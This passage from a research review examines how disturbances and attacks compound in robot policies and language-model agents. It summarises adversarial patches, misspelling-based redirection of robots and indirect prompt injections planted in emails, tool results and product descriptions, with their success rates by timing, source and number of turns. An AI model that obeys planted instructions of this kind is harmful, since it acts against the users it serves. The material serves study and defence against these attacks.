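| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning, which pastes patches onto images from the expert's own runs, worked about as well as the adapter, and the researchers don't claim that either is better. Training on ordinary image distortions, such as changes in color and brightness, had no effect.

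This does not contradict the theory, in which a cloned policy lacks demonstrations of recovery, because the adapter's training contained none. The target actions came from the original policy, and only in states where that policy could already finish the task once the patch was gone. The adapter therefore learned to ignore the patch but gained no new ways to recover. Fine-tuning on patched expert images teaches a policy much the same thing.

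The delay mattered far more than the training method. Waiting for five chunks instead of one, a difference of 1.6 seconds, lowered the adapter's score by 27 percentage points on LIBERO-Long and 49 on LIBERO-Goal. The methods that trained on adversarial images differed from one another by at most 8 points at any given delay. With only 26 or 28 test runs per suite for each trained model, small differences mean little, but the effect of delay is large on both suites. The adapter started at a preset time, so these figures don't include the mistakes a real detector would make.

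### Faults and intermittent attacks

Even without an attacker, a temporary fault can harm a robot's performance after the fault has ended. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, released it, and let the policy continue with a healthy arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot finished its task. They did not compare the fault with other errors of equal size, so the experiment can't show whether a locked joint does more or less harm than an attack of the same strength.

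Their other tests, with faults that last for the whole run, suggest that the robot's path matters more than its accuracy at any one step. They gave one robot a standard controller that knew which joint had locked and used the others to get as close as possible to each commanded position. Average success was about 47% with the controller and just over 48% without it. According to Jo and colleagues, small leftover errors still carried the arm off its usual course. Their own method, which learns to steer the arm back towards the path a healthy robot would have taken, raised average success to 55%.

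*ARB4WM*, the benchmark in which attacks on the two halves of a run did roughly additive damage, contains another comparison that points the other way. Zhang and colleagues also attacked only every second, fourth or sixth frame. R2-Dreamer, the most robust of their four agents overall, scored 0.581 with every frame attacked, 0.771 with every second frame attacked and 0.937 with every fourth. (These are averages over five attacks and random noise, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.)

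The damage from attacked frames compounds. Even if the undisturbed agent had a perfect score of 1, attacking a quarter of the frames lowers the score by only 0.063, so the losses from attacking each quarter separately would add up to about 0.25. Attacking every frame lowers the score by 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues explain that clean frames partly restore the agent's internal memory before the next attacked frame. The inertia of the simulated body may also smooth out an isolated wrong action. Either way, the two comparisons are compatible if most errors fade within a few frames, because neighboring errors can then reinforce each other while errors in different halves of a run are mostly too far apart to interact.

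### Steering a robot to a different task

Growing errors can also be a problem for the attacker. An attacker who only wants a robot to fail can let its errors grow, but making it put a bowl on a particular plate requires precise control until the end of the task.

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, made robots carry out an attacker's task by changing a few characters of their written instructions. In one example, a misspelling of "stove" led the robot to put a bowl on a plate instead. The altered text could not mention the attacker's target. Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 83% to 97.5% of simulated runs, counting only runs in which the robot could do both the original task and the attacker's when asked plainly. It also worked on a small physical arm.

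The attacker changes the instruction only once, before the run begins, but the policy reads it again at every decision, so every step is under attack. The same is true of an office assistant with a doctored email in its prompt.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues prove a limit on how far the redirected robot can end up from where a robot with the attacker's task as its open instruction would have finished. After K decisions, numbered from zero, the distance is at most

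L · Σ α^(K−1−k) · ε(k)

Here ε(k) is the difference between the actions that the two instructions produce at decision k, in the state the redirected robot has reached. L bounds how much a change in action can change the state, and α is the largest factor by which a gap between the two runs can be multiplied from one decision to the next. This is the one-number model again, with the action mismatches as the nudges. When α is above 1, early mismatches matter most, so the attacker has to get the robot's behavior right from the beginning.

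Distribution shift also affects the attacker. A wording that looks effective on recorded images may fail when the robot runs, because it leads the robot into situations that the recordings don't contain. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore tested candidate wordings in full runs and added the resulting states to their data, much as DAgger does for a learner.

In the successful attacks, the robot behaved for most of the run as though it had received the other instruction, including in states that its own earlier actions had produced. The researchers traced the effect in one model to its internal representation of the misspelled word. When they restored that representation to its normal value, the robot's first actions no longer tended towards the attacker's target. The attack thus redirects the robot's ordinary skill, including its ability to correct itself, towards that target, and doesn't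 depend on small errors becoming large ones.

That makes the attack easier to stop by correcting the instructions. In tests on one model, correcting the spelling of each instruction reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 32%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of approved tasks reduced it to 7%, while the robot kept 94% of its normal performance. Such a list suits a robot with a fixed set of jobs, but would be hard to write for one that has to accept any request.

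## Experiments that alter what a language-model agent reads

Researchers who study language-model agents use a *paired design*, much like the one in the patch-removal experiment on robots. An agent does a task twice under the same fixed settings, once with normal inputs and once with an input altered. The researchers compare the two runs step by step to see where they first differ, whether the difference spreads to later steps, and whether the agent recovers.

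A single clean run is not enough for this comparison, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how often runs differ by chance. A small OpenAI model received its own output as input for 30 steps, and Kaplanski sorted the resulting texts into clusters of similar content. Two unaltered runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. When Kaplanski inserted extra text partway through, up to 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from their unaltered partners. The inserted text accounted for about 32 of those percentage points, but a researcher without repeated clean runs would have attributed all 67 to it.

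### Differences that stay hidden until one token changes

Experimenters can remove the deliberate randomness from a model's output by making it always choose its highest-rated token (a word or part of a word). Two runs can still diverge if their inputs differ very slightly, and rounding differences in the hardware are sometimes enough to cause this. To study this divergence in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added a tiny random change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and compared the runs.

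In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first. The gap between their internal states sometimes shrank. Eventually the remaining difference changed one token. Every later choice depended on that token, so the runs separated quickly until the distance between them levelled off.

This differs from the smooth growth of the one-number model, and exponential curves generally fitted the measurements poorly. A difference too small to change a token has no visible effect, but once one token differs, the text carries the difference forward. This also makes it hard to use the size of a change to predict when its effect will appear.

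The delay depended on how much earlier text the model could use. When Jaca and colleagues limited the model to a moderate number of recent tokens, the altered prompt dropped out of range before any generated token changed, and the runs never separated. With a much longer range, they separated after a delay.

These experiments measured distance, not correctness. Separation doesn't necessarily mean harm, since two solutions to an equation can share hardly a sentence and still reach the same answer. An attacker who edits an email also has to change at least one token at the start, so the hidden stage matters more for explaining chance variation than attacks.

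### Alterations to scientific problems

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, measured harm directly. Their benchmark, SciARP, contains 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, each divided into 3 to 13 turns that build on one another. They defined 13 types of alteration, such as a changed unit, a false premise, corrupted data, or pressure to accept an authority's opinion. They tested eight models from Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic on clean and altered versions of the problems, with three fresh runs in each condition.

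One example asks for the wavelength of a moving electron. The altered version gives the electron's mass in grams instead of kilograms. The agent uses the number without converting it, so its calculated momentum is a thousand times too large and the resulting wavelength is a thousand times too small. It later checks its conversion from meters to picometers, which is correct, but misses the earlier mistake.

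A run counted as a success only if the final answer was right and the reasoning behind it was valid. A language model and human annotators judged this separately, without knowing which runs were altered, and any disagreement counted against the agent. The average loss of accuracy varied widely:

- 9 percentage points for changes to how the problem was stated;
- 22 points for changes to the evidence;
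- 51 points for changes to the reasoning, such as a suggestion to use an unsuitable method;
- 32 points for pressure on the conclusion.

The agents usually continued as if nothing were wrong. When evidence was altered, the share of turns that moved the task forward fell by only about 1 percentage point, while accuracy fell much more. Good performance on clean problems did not guarantee robustness. In the false-premise test, GPT-5.6 solved 96% of the clean problems and Claude Opus 5 solved 89%, but a false premise lowered GPT-5.6's score by 31 points and Claude Opus 5's by only 17.

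Some effects took several turns to appear. Of the failures caused by false citations, 74% appeared only after at least two further turns, as did 58% of those caused by corrupted data. By contrast, 94% of the failures caused by unfamiliar terminology appeared immediately. Much of the delay comes from the design of the tasks, because Lyu and colleagues placed these alterations where a later turn would need the affected information, and a wrong figure does no harm until the agent uses it. A robot's displacement, however, may grow a little at every step until the robot misses its target.

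Once an effect had spread beyond the turn where it first appeared, it disappeared before the end in 17.1% of cases and lasted to the final turn in 82.9%. (The 17.1% is not a recovery rate in the sense of the share of disturbed runs that succeed. With corrupted data, for example, 49% of runs still succeeded, compared with 94% of clean runs.)

These figures show that errors last, but not that they grow. In the electron example, the result stays wrong by a factor of a thousand from the first mistake to the last turn. In another example, the problem omits the radioactivity of living wood, and the agent assumes a figure 2% too low when dating a fossil. The error shrinks in the resulting age, which is only about 1% too low because it depends on the logarithm of that figure.

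The altered text also stays in the conversation, so an agent may reread a false premise at every later turn. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a failure to recover from the effect of repeated exposure. The researchers traced each effect by comparing an altered run with a paired unaltered run, so a chance mistake in the altered run could look like a delayed effect of the alteration.

### Early and late alterations

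Lyu and colleagues varied the timing of seven types of alteration. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the eight models.

| Alteration | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scientific term | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Different unit | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Changed symbol | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Missing condition | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| Contradiction between steps | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
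| Correlation treated as causation | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Unsuitable method suggested | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

Late alterations did more harm than early ones for all seven types, although two types did the most harm in the middle. This is compatible with the proofs for discrete decisions, where an early mistake can do more total damage because more steps remain. Those proofs add up the damage at every step, whereas SciARP scores success once, at the end, so an uncorrected error causes one failure whether it happens early or late.

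If agents sometimes repair their errors, early errors should do less harm than late ones because the agent has more turns in which to notice them. Without any repair, timing would not affect this score. If the early and late positions are five turns apart, the losses from a different scientific term would fit an agent that repairs about 19% of its surviving errors each turn, and the losses from an unsuitable method would fit a repair rate of about 4%. In the one-number model, repair corresponds to *a* below 1, so a single nudge does the most damage at the last step.

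Another possible explanation, besides repair, is that a late alteration is closer to the answer and may change it directly, while an early one may affect a detail that hardly matters. The result for unsuitable methods depends heavily on one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which lost 43 points from early suggestions and 75 from late ones. Without it, the average loss rises only from 28.8 to 31.9, and Claude Opus 5's loss fell from 23.5 to 16.0.

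### One alteration or three

If errors compound, three alterations should do more than three times the harm of one. Lyu and colleagues found the opposite for most types. Going from one contradiction to three raised the loss from 59.2 to 76.2 points, and going from one unsuitable suggestion to three raised it from 44.8 to 72.5. (Losses from a single alteration differ from those in their other tests, probably because only some tasks have room for three.)

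But losses this large can't triple, because an agent that solves about 90% of clean problems has only about 90 points to lose. A fairer comparison assumes that each alteration independently ruins the same share of otherwise successful runs. If one alteration leaves half of those runs successful, two leave a quarter and three leave an eighth. The last column below applies this rule to the loss from one alteration, using the clean accuracy in SciARP's main test.

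| Alteration | Loss from one | Loss from two | Loss from three | Expected from three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different scientific term | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 15.1 |
| False premise | 26.9 | 48.2 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
| Corrupted data | 36.2 | 43.9 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Conflicting sources | 6.7 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 18.7 |
| Contradiction between steps | 59.2 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Unsuitable method suggested | 44.8 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |

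Multiple false premises do almost exactly as much harm as they would if each acted independently. Corrupted data does much less harm than independence predicts, perhaps because some problems fail after the first alteration while others can withstand several. Two conflicting sources do about three times the harm of one, and two unsuitable suggestions cause a loss somewhat larger than the 67 points that independence predicts. But in both cases the loss is slightly smaller with three than with two, which looks more like noise or a ceiling than steady compounding.

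These results don't measure what a determined attacker could do, because Lyu and colleagues fixed every alteration before the agents ran and optimized none of them against a particular model. An attacker could try many false premises and keep the one that works best, or combine alterations that reinforce one another. In the patch-removal experiment, an optimized patch did far more harm than random errors of the same size. No comparable experiment on language-model agents separates the effect of an alteration's size from the effect of how well an attacker chose it.

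### Which input the alteration affects

Whereas SciARP changes the content of a problem, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares changes to four inputs that an office assistant depends on: the user's request, the employer's written procedures, context carried over from earlier interactions, and tool descriptions. The researchers removed information from each input, added irrelevant information, or made some of the original information wrong. Ten models attempted 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and another 25 tasks that required several software applications.

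The average score fell from 70 to 55 on the professional tasks and from 25 to 18 on the software tasks. Changes to written procedures did the most harm on the professional tasks, while leaving information out of the user's request did by far the most harm on the software tasks. An attacker seeking to do the most harm would therefore need to know what kind of work the agent does.

Small edits can do more harm than conspicuous ones. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. One rewrite falsely described a file-reading tool as limited to certain file types. The tool still worked, so the agent got no error message that might have prompted it to look again. Each result comes from only 19 altered runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

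Success rates also don't measure all of the damage. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite an alteration, it used 73% more tokens on average than in successful clean runs. The median hardly changed, so the increase came mainly from a few recoveries that used very many tokens.

Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task only once, so a lucky clean run makes all 12 alterations of that task look harmful. The averages over many tasks and models are more reliable than those for any one model, but without repeated clean runs nobody can tell how much of each difference is due to chance.

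They also read the full record of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never indicated that anything might be wrong. The most common response, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. This fits the long-lasting errors in SciARP. Because they read only failed runs, their count doesn't measure how often agents recover after noticing a problem.

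### How far a rewording spreads

An alteration can change an agent's answer without containing anything false. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) reworded questions by paraphrasing them or substituting synonyms, and compared the effects with those of reordering, reformatting or adding an irrelevant sentence. They intended every edit to preserve the correct answer. Across ten models and three sets of reasoning problems, rewording changed the agent's final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the other edits did, when the edits were matched for size.

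Comparing one class of edit with another removes much of the chance variation, because random differences between runs affect both. The main weakness is that a small language model was used to decide whether two questions or answers were equivalent. A second model rechecked 1,486 of these decisions and agreed only moderately. On that sample, rewording had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations of model, task and agent design.

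Zhang and Guo then compared 1,800 runs of an eleventh model step by step. Both classes of edit left the first step about equally similar to the original. From the second step on, rewording changed the agent's intermediate reasoning more than the other class did, lowering similarity by an extra 5.6 percentage points at step 2, 9.3 at step 3, 8.8 at step 4 and at most 10.5 at later steps. Zhang and Guo call this stealth divergence because a monitor that checks only the first action would miss it.

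The extra divergence lasted, but it was small. Rewording affected only 0.17 more steps on average, and the difference in similarity grew little after step 3. In the earlier test of ten models, the effect on the number of steps was clear only for school arithmetic. On the tasks where Zhang and Guo expected the largest effect, rewording changed the eleventh model's final answer only about 1 percentage point more often than the other edits did.

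### How long the inserted text stays in memory

In Kaplanski's recursive loops, memory strongly influenced whether a disturbance lasted. The model continued a growing text, into which Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens written to fit in naturally. About 40 tokens were enough to make half the runs end in a different cluster from their unaltered partners. However, 35% of unaltered pairs also ended in different clusters, so the insertions had a smaller effect than the 50% figure suggests.

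Kaplanski therefore used a stricter measure, which counted a run only if the inserted text immediately moved it to a new cluster and it ended outside its original cluster. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs with 400 inserted tokens met this standard. The inserted text usually dropped out within 10 to 15 steps, and many runs drifted back to their original cluster. When the loop kept everything, the share passed 50% at about 400 inserted tokens and reached 75 to 80% at 1,500.

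Deleting the inserted text comes close to testing whether lasting damage comes from the loop itself or from the agent rereading that text. If the loop itself sustained the error, the deletion should make little difference, but it made a large one. Jaca and colleagues also saw a large difference when they limited how far back a model could read. Much of the persistence therefore seems to come from rereading the inserted text, and an office assistant that never clears its prompt would be vulnerable in the same way.

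However, some of the effect remains after the text is gone. More than a third of the runs with short memory stayed outside their original cluster because the model's own later output carried the change forward. A few of those runs would have left their cluster by chance even without the text.

A loop with no task is very different from a working agent. Its final text has no correct answer, so a move to another cluster may do no harm. Kaplanski also used two small models from one company. Off-topic insertions had little effect in these continuing texts, which suggests that content matters as well as length. When Kaplanski built long insertions by repeating one passage instead of joining different ones, the share of runs that stayed away from their original cluster fell from 74–79% to 54–58%.

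### Errors planted in a model's own history

A wrong answer can also make a model more likely to give further wrong answers, which is closer to what compounding meant in the original theory. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models almost never failed at the first turn, but even the best of those tested without reasoning before answering had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

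To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so input length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop *self-conditioning* and suggest that it occurs because models learn to continue text the way it began. Larger models were no less susceptible to it.

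A rough calculation shows how an attacker could use this. Suppose a model's chance of error at each turn is 1% plus half the share of its earlier answers that were wrong. One error planted at the first turn then leads to about ten more by turn 100. An error planted at turn 50 leads to only about 0.4 more, because 49 mostly correct answers dilute it. Here early errors do the most harm, which is the reverse of the pattern in SciARP. (The assumed 50% is only an illustration, and a different value would change both numbers.)

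Sinha and colleagues found, however, that earlier mistakes did not affect the models they tested that reason in writing before they answer. In their tests of such models, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) likewise found that GPT-5 completed the longest chains of tasks and recovered from errors most often. Chain length and recovery were only partly related, though, and some smaller models recovered well despite completing shorter chains.

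These results can be consistent with those from SciARP, where the newer models still carried most errors to the end. In the addition task, the correct numbers remain in the prompt, so a model can do the next sum correctly whatever its history contains. In SciARP, the information that the agent needs may be wrong. Careful reasoning from wrong information still leads to a false conclusion unless the agent questions that information, which the agents that Xu and colleagues studied rarely did.

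Planted histories have another limitation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that researchers had demonstrated self-conditioning only in tasks with no environment for the agent to change. In those tasks, a wrong total exists only in the text, but an agent's mistake can also leave behind a wrong file or a completed payment. If the office assistant pays the wrong account, deleting that step from its history may keep the mistake from encouraging others. But the money is still gone, and the assistant no longer has a record showing that it should ask for it back.

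## Experiments that vary when a malicious instruction arrives

The alterations in SciARP and *AgentPerturb* mostly made the agents' information wrong or incomplete. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker instead plants an instruction in something the agent reads, like the instruction to forward the mailbox that was hidden in an email to the office assistant. Several research groups have moved such an instruction earlier or later in a run and measured how often agents obeyed it.

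Early instructions can succeed more often than late ones whether or not errors compound. If errors compound, an early instruction's first small effects have more steps in which to grow. Even if they don't, an early instruction stays in the prompt for longer, and the agent may finish its task before it reaches a late one. Suppose the office assistant has a 2% chance of obeying a planted instruction at each step while the instruction is in its prompt. In a run of 50 steps, it obeys an instruction that arrives at step 10 about 55% of the time, and one that arrives at step 45 about 10% of the time.

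### Instructions that the agent never reads

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, wrote 20 office tasks that each normally took three tool calls, and planted a malicious instruction in one tool result, varying its position from the first result to the fifth. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It obeyed the instruction in 60% of runs when it was in the first result, 20% when it was in the second, 10% when it was in the third, and 0% when it was in the fourth or fifth.

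| Position of the instruction | Obeyed | Reached it but did not obey | Finished without reaching it | Share obeying among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

From the second position on, most attacks that failed did so because the agent finished before reading the instruction. In one task, the user asked what meetings were scheduled for the week. The agent checked the calendar, answered and stopped, so it never saw an instruction planted in the contact list. In every task, the normal sequence ends before the fourth and fifth positions.

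Nearly all of the first drop occurs because fewer agents reached the instruction. If those that reached it had obeyed 67% of the time at every position, the success rate at the second position would have been 23%, close to the observed 20%. The same calculation gives 23% for the third position, but the observed rate was only 10%. Rashidi suggests that by then the agent has read enough harmless results for the instruction to look out of place. That may be right, but the evidence is only that agents obeyed in 2 of the 7 runs that reached the instruction there, compared with 12 of 18 at the first position. If position made no difference, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The tasks that last until the third result may also differ from those that end sooner.

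The four file-handling tasks support the exposure explanation. They usually require the agent to open a file at the second step. The malicious instruction succeeded in three of the four tasks when it was placed at the second position and in two when it was placed at the first. Raising the limit on the agent's turns from three to seven had almost no effect on the success rates, because the agent finished without using the extra turns.

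Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, never obeyed the instruction at any position. But when the instruction was in the first tool result, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the instruction in those runs. It resisted in the other 11, but that is a small sample, and a model that obeyed a fifth of such instructions would still have about a 9% chance of resisting all 11.

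### Timing when the agent does read the instruction

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted only runs in which the agent had read the planted instruction. Their timing test used one office task that draws on four sources: a team chat, a code review, a wiki and an issue tracker. They ran the task in all 24 reading orders and planted the instruction in each source in turn, so every source came first, second, third and last equally often.

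Over 1,440 runs, an agent using GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, obeyed 6.8% of the malicious instructions it read first, 3.5% of those it read second, 5.4% of those it read third and 4.9% of those it read last. These differences could be due to chance. This is the cleanest of the timing tests, and it shows no sign that an early instruction gains strength during the run, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence intervals run from 4.4% to 10.4% for the first position and from 3.0% to 7.9% for the last, so the true rate at one position could be twice the rate at the other. The first and last positions are also only three reads apart, in a single task.

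An instruction's source made a larger difference than the reading order. In the same runs, the agent obeyed 6.9% of instructions in the team chat and 1.4% of those in the issue tracker. In coding tasks, it obeyed the same instruction 2.6 times as often in a project's documentation as in its code or data files. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, obeyed 51% of instructions at the end of a document and 40% of those at the start.

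This complicates a result that seems to favor compounding. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that instructions succeeded more often when agents met them earlier. Their 87 simulated tasks took nearly 16 steps on average. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, all from 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. They planted instructions only at points that an agent had reached in clean runs, so exposure should explain much less of the effect here than in Rashidi's experiment.

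Mou and colleagues compared the earliest available planting point with the second earliest and with a random one. Each point is a different field in the agent's environment, so moving the instruction changed its source as well as its timing. An early instruction also stayed in the prompt for more steps, which could raise its success rate even if its effect didn't grow. Running long tasks in every reading order, as Guo and colleagues did with their short one, would separate timing from source, but earlier instructions would still stay in the prompt for more steps.

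An older experiment found no consistent effect of timing. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer from screenshots, and placed the malicious instruction either in the first email or message the agent would see or in a later one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was more vulnerable to late instructions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was more vulnerable to early ones. If compounding were the main influence, both models should have been more vulnerable to early instructions.

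Timing may matter mostly because it determines what the agent is doing when it reads the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of runs when Cao and colleagues asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when they asked it to summarize them. They think an instruction seems more plausible when it resembles the work already under way. If so, the best time to attack an office assistant depends on when it does work similar to the attacker's task, which could be early or late in a run.

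Longer tasks did not make hijacking more likely. In Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, agents obeyed 24% of the malicious instructions they read in single tasks, 12% in combinations of two or three tasks, and 11% in combinations of four or five. If hijacks developed from small early effects, they should have been more common in longer tasks, where those effects had more time to grow. The comparison is imperfect because the short and long tasks had different content.

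Some recent models obey malicious instructions so rarely that a timing effect would be hard to detect. With the same fixed wording, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all from 2026, obeyed at most 2.6% of the instructions they read in any of three kinds of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed between 19% and 67%. These rates depend on the attacker's skill as well as the model's resistance. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to write the instructions, those instructions had a 33% success rate against GPT-5.4 in 30 test cases, while three standard wordings never succeeded.

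### Attacks spread over several turns

An attacker can also plant several pieces of text that work together. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of such attacks, with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. The attacker is the user in some cases and alters what the agent reads in others. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was allowed more turns. One attack that alters what the agent reads adds the attacker's task to the user's. Its success rate reached about 80% against GPT-4o with a limit of five turns, and about 90% against Qwen-3 with a limit of three.

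They also compared this attack with a single planted message. The last column of the table, calculated from their one-message results, gives the chance that at least one of five messages would succeed if each were an independent attempt.

| Model and year of release | One message | Attack over several turns | Five independent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 50.7% | 86.8% | 97% |
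| GPT-4o (2024) | 62.5% | 79.9% | 99% |
| Qwen-3 (2025) | 81.9% | 93.1% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 2.1% | 21.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 41.0% | 43.1% | 93% |

The longer attack beat the success rate expected from five independent attempts only against GPT-5.1. The calculation overstates the effect of repetition, because an agent that ignores a message once will probably ignore it again. Still, it shows that a large gain from extra turns does not necessarily mean that the turns build on one another.

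At least three things could produce the rising curves. The first is that more turns give an attack more attempts. If each turn had an independent 27.5% chance of success, an attack would succeed within five turns 80% of the time, even though the fifth turn would be no more effective than the first. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026), a study of attacks on chatbots, notes that cumulative success rates cannot fall as turns are added, so they measure how quickly successes arrive. The study therefore examines separately how the risk changes within a conversation. The second possible cause is that an attack divided into several parts can't succeed until it has had enough turns to deliver them all.

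The second explanation is that the attacker adapts. In *AgentLAB*, the attacker examined the agent's behavior and revised the planted text after a failure. Allowing more revisions also raised the success rate, though more gradually than allowing more turns. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the number of turns matters more. That conclusion fits their curves but doesn't explain why turns matter.

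Only the third explanation, accumulation, resembles compounding. Earlier planted texts, or the agent's own responses to them, may change the agent's state so that a later text works better. For example, an office assistant that has accepted one false claim about a supplier may be more likely to accept the next one.

The benefit of extra turns can also come almost entirely from one type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested agents that authorize payments. For attacks that relied on forged receipts, using several turns raised successes from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. In the largest other category, successes rose only from 5 in 18,885 attempts to 13 in 17,666. An average over all the attacks would have suggested that long interactions make agents more vulnerable in general, although most of the attacks gained little from them.

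### How to separate attempts, adaptation and accumulation

A simple improvement would be to report the success rate at each turn among runs in which the attack has not yet succeeded. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, recommends reporting success per attempt as well as the cumulative figure. If extra turns only give the attack more attempts, the rate per turn should stay level, or fall as the more vulnerable cases drop out. A rising rate would suggest adaptation or accumulation, but would not show which.

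To separate those two, researchers would need to run a replay with the same paired design as the experiments on altered information. They would take the last planted text from a successful attack and show it to the agent at the same point in the same task under two conditions. One condition would keep the earlier planted texts and the agent's responses to them, while the other would give the agent a history without any attack. Each condition would need many repeated runs.

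If the last text worked equally well in both, the earlier turns would have helped only the attacker, by providing more attempts or by revealing which wording works. Testing the attacker's first text in the same way would show whether the wording had improved. If the last text worked better after the attacked history, some effect of the earlier turns would have accumulated in the agent's state. Experimenters could also delete the earlier planted texts but keep the agent's own responses and any files it had changed. That would show whether the effect lasts when the agent can't reread those texts, which Kaplanski's experiments with short memory could test only in loops with no task.

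Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran a similar test on chatbots by removing the earliest attacker messages and replaying the rest in a new conversation. On average, about half the messages were enough for the attack to succeed, so many early turns seem to have served mainly to help the attacker find the later ones. But in longer attacks the last message alone was often not enough, so the effects of earlier messages may still accumulate to some extent.

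One attack in *AgentLAB* would suit a direct test of growth in a tool-using agent. It alters product descriptions so that a shopping agent told to save money gradually comes to favor other qualities. In one example, the agent bought a shirt for $49.99 when it would otherwise have paid $13.71. The attack succeeded in 79% of cases against GPT-4o and 5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jiang and colleagues plotted success against the number of turns for two other attacks but not for this one. Plotting the price paid against the number of altered descriptions the agent had read would show whether each description raises the price by about the same amount as the one before or by more.

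## Observations of errors in ordinary agent runs

Records of runs without an attacker show how often agents recover from their own errors on realistic tasks that last dozens of steps. A wrong file or a false belief may affect later steps in much the same way if an attacker introduced it.

### Recovery after a first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs and released their annotations as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. In 1,851 of the runs, agents worked in a computer terminal, a category the researchers call computer use. In another 565 they repaired software, and in the remaining 102 they analyzed biological data. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

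A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision that changed something, so reading a file could not count. The decision also had to be wrong given what the agent knew at the time and lead away from any path to a solution, although a later step could undo the harm. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on its position, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

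Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The agent recovered, which they define as still solving the task, in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5%, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that noticed had usually seen an error message, and they noticed without one in only about one run in seven.

The 30.5% figure mostly reflects computer use, which supplied 829 of the 1,122 runs. After a first mistake, agents solved 19% of computer-use tasks but 72% of software tasks. The published shares imply that, in runs without a marked mistake, agents solved about half of computer-use tasks and about 77% of software tasks. Success rates were therefore roughly 30 percentage points lower after a first mistake in computer use, but only about 5 points lower in software.

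Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software work, a failing test can expose a mistake that the agent's own reasoning missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. Within each of these two domains, however, agents that noticed their mistake solved the task about as often as agents that didn't. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on noticing and recovery directional because the samples were smaller than in the rest of their work.

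### A chain with two states

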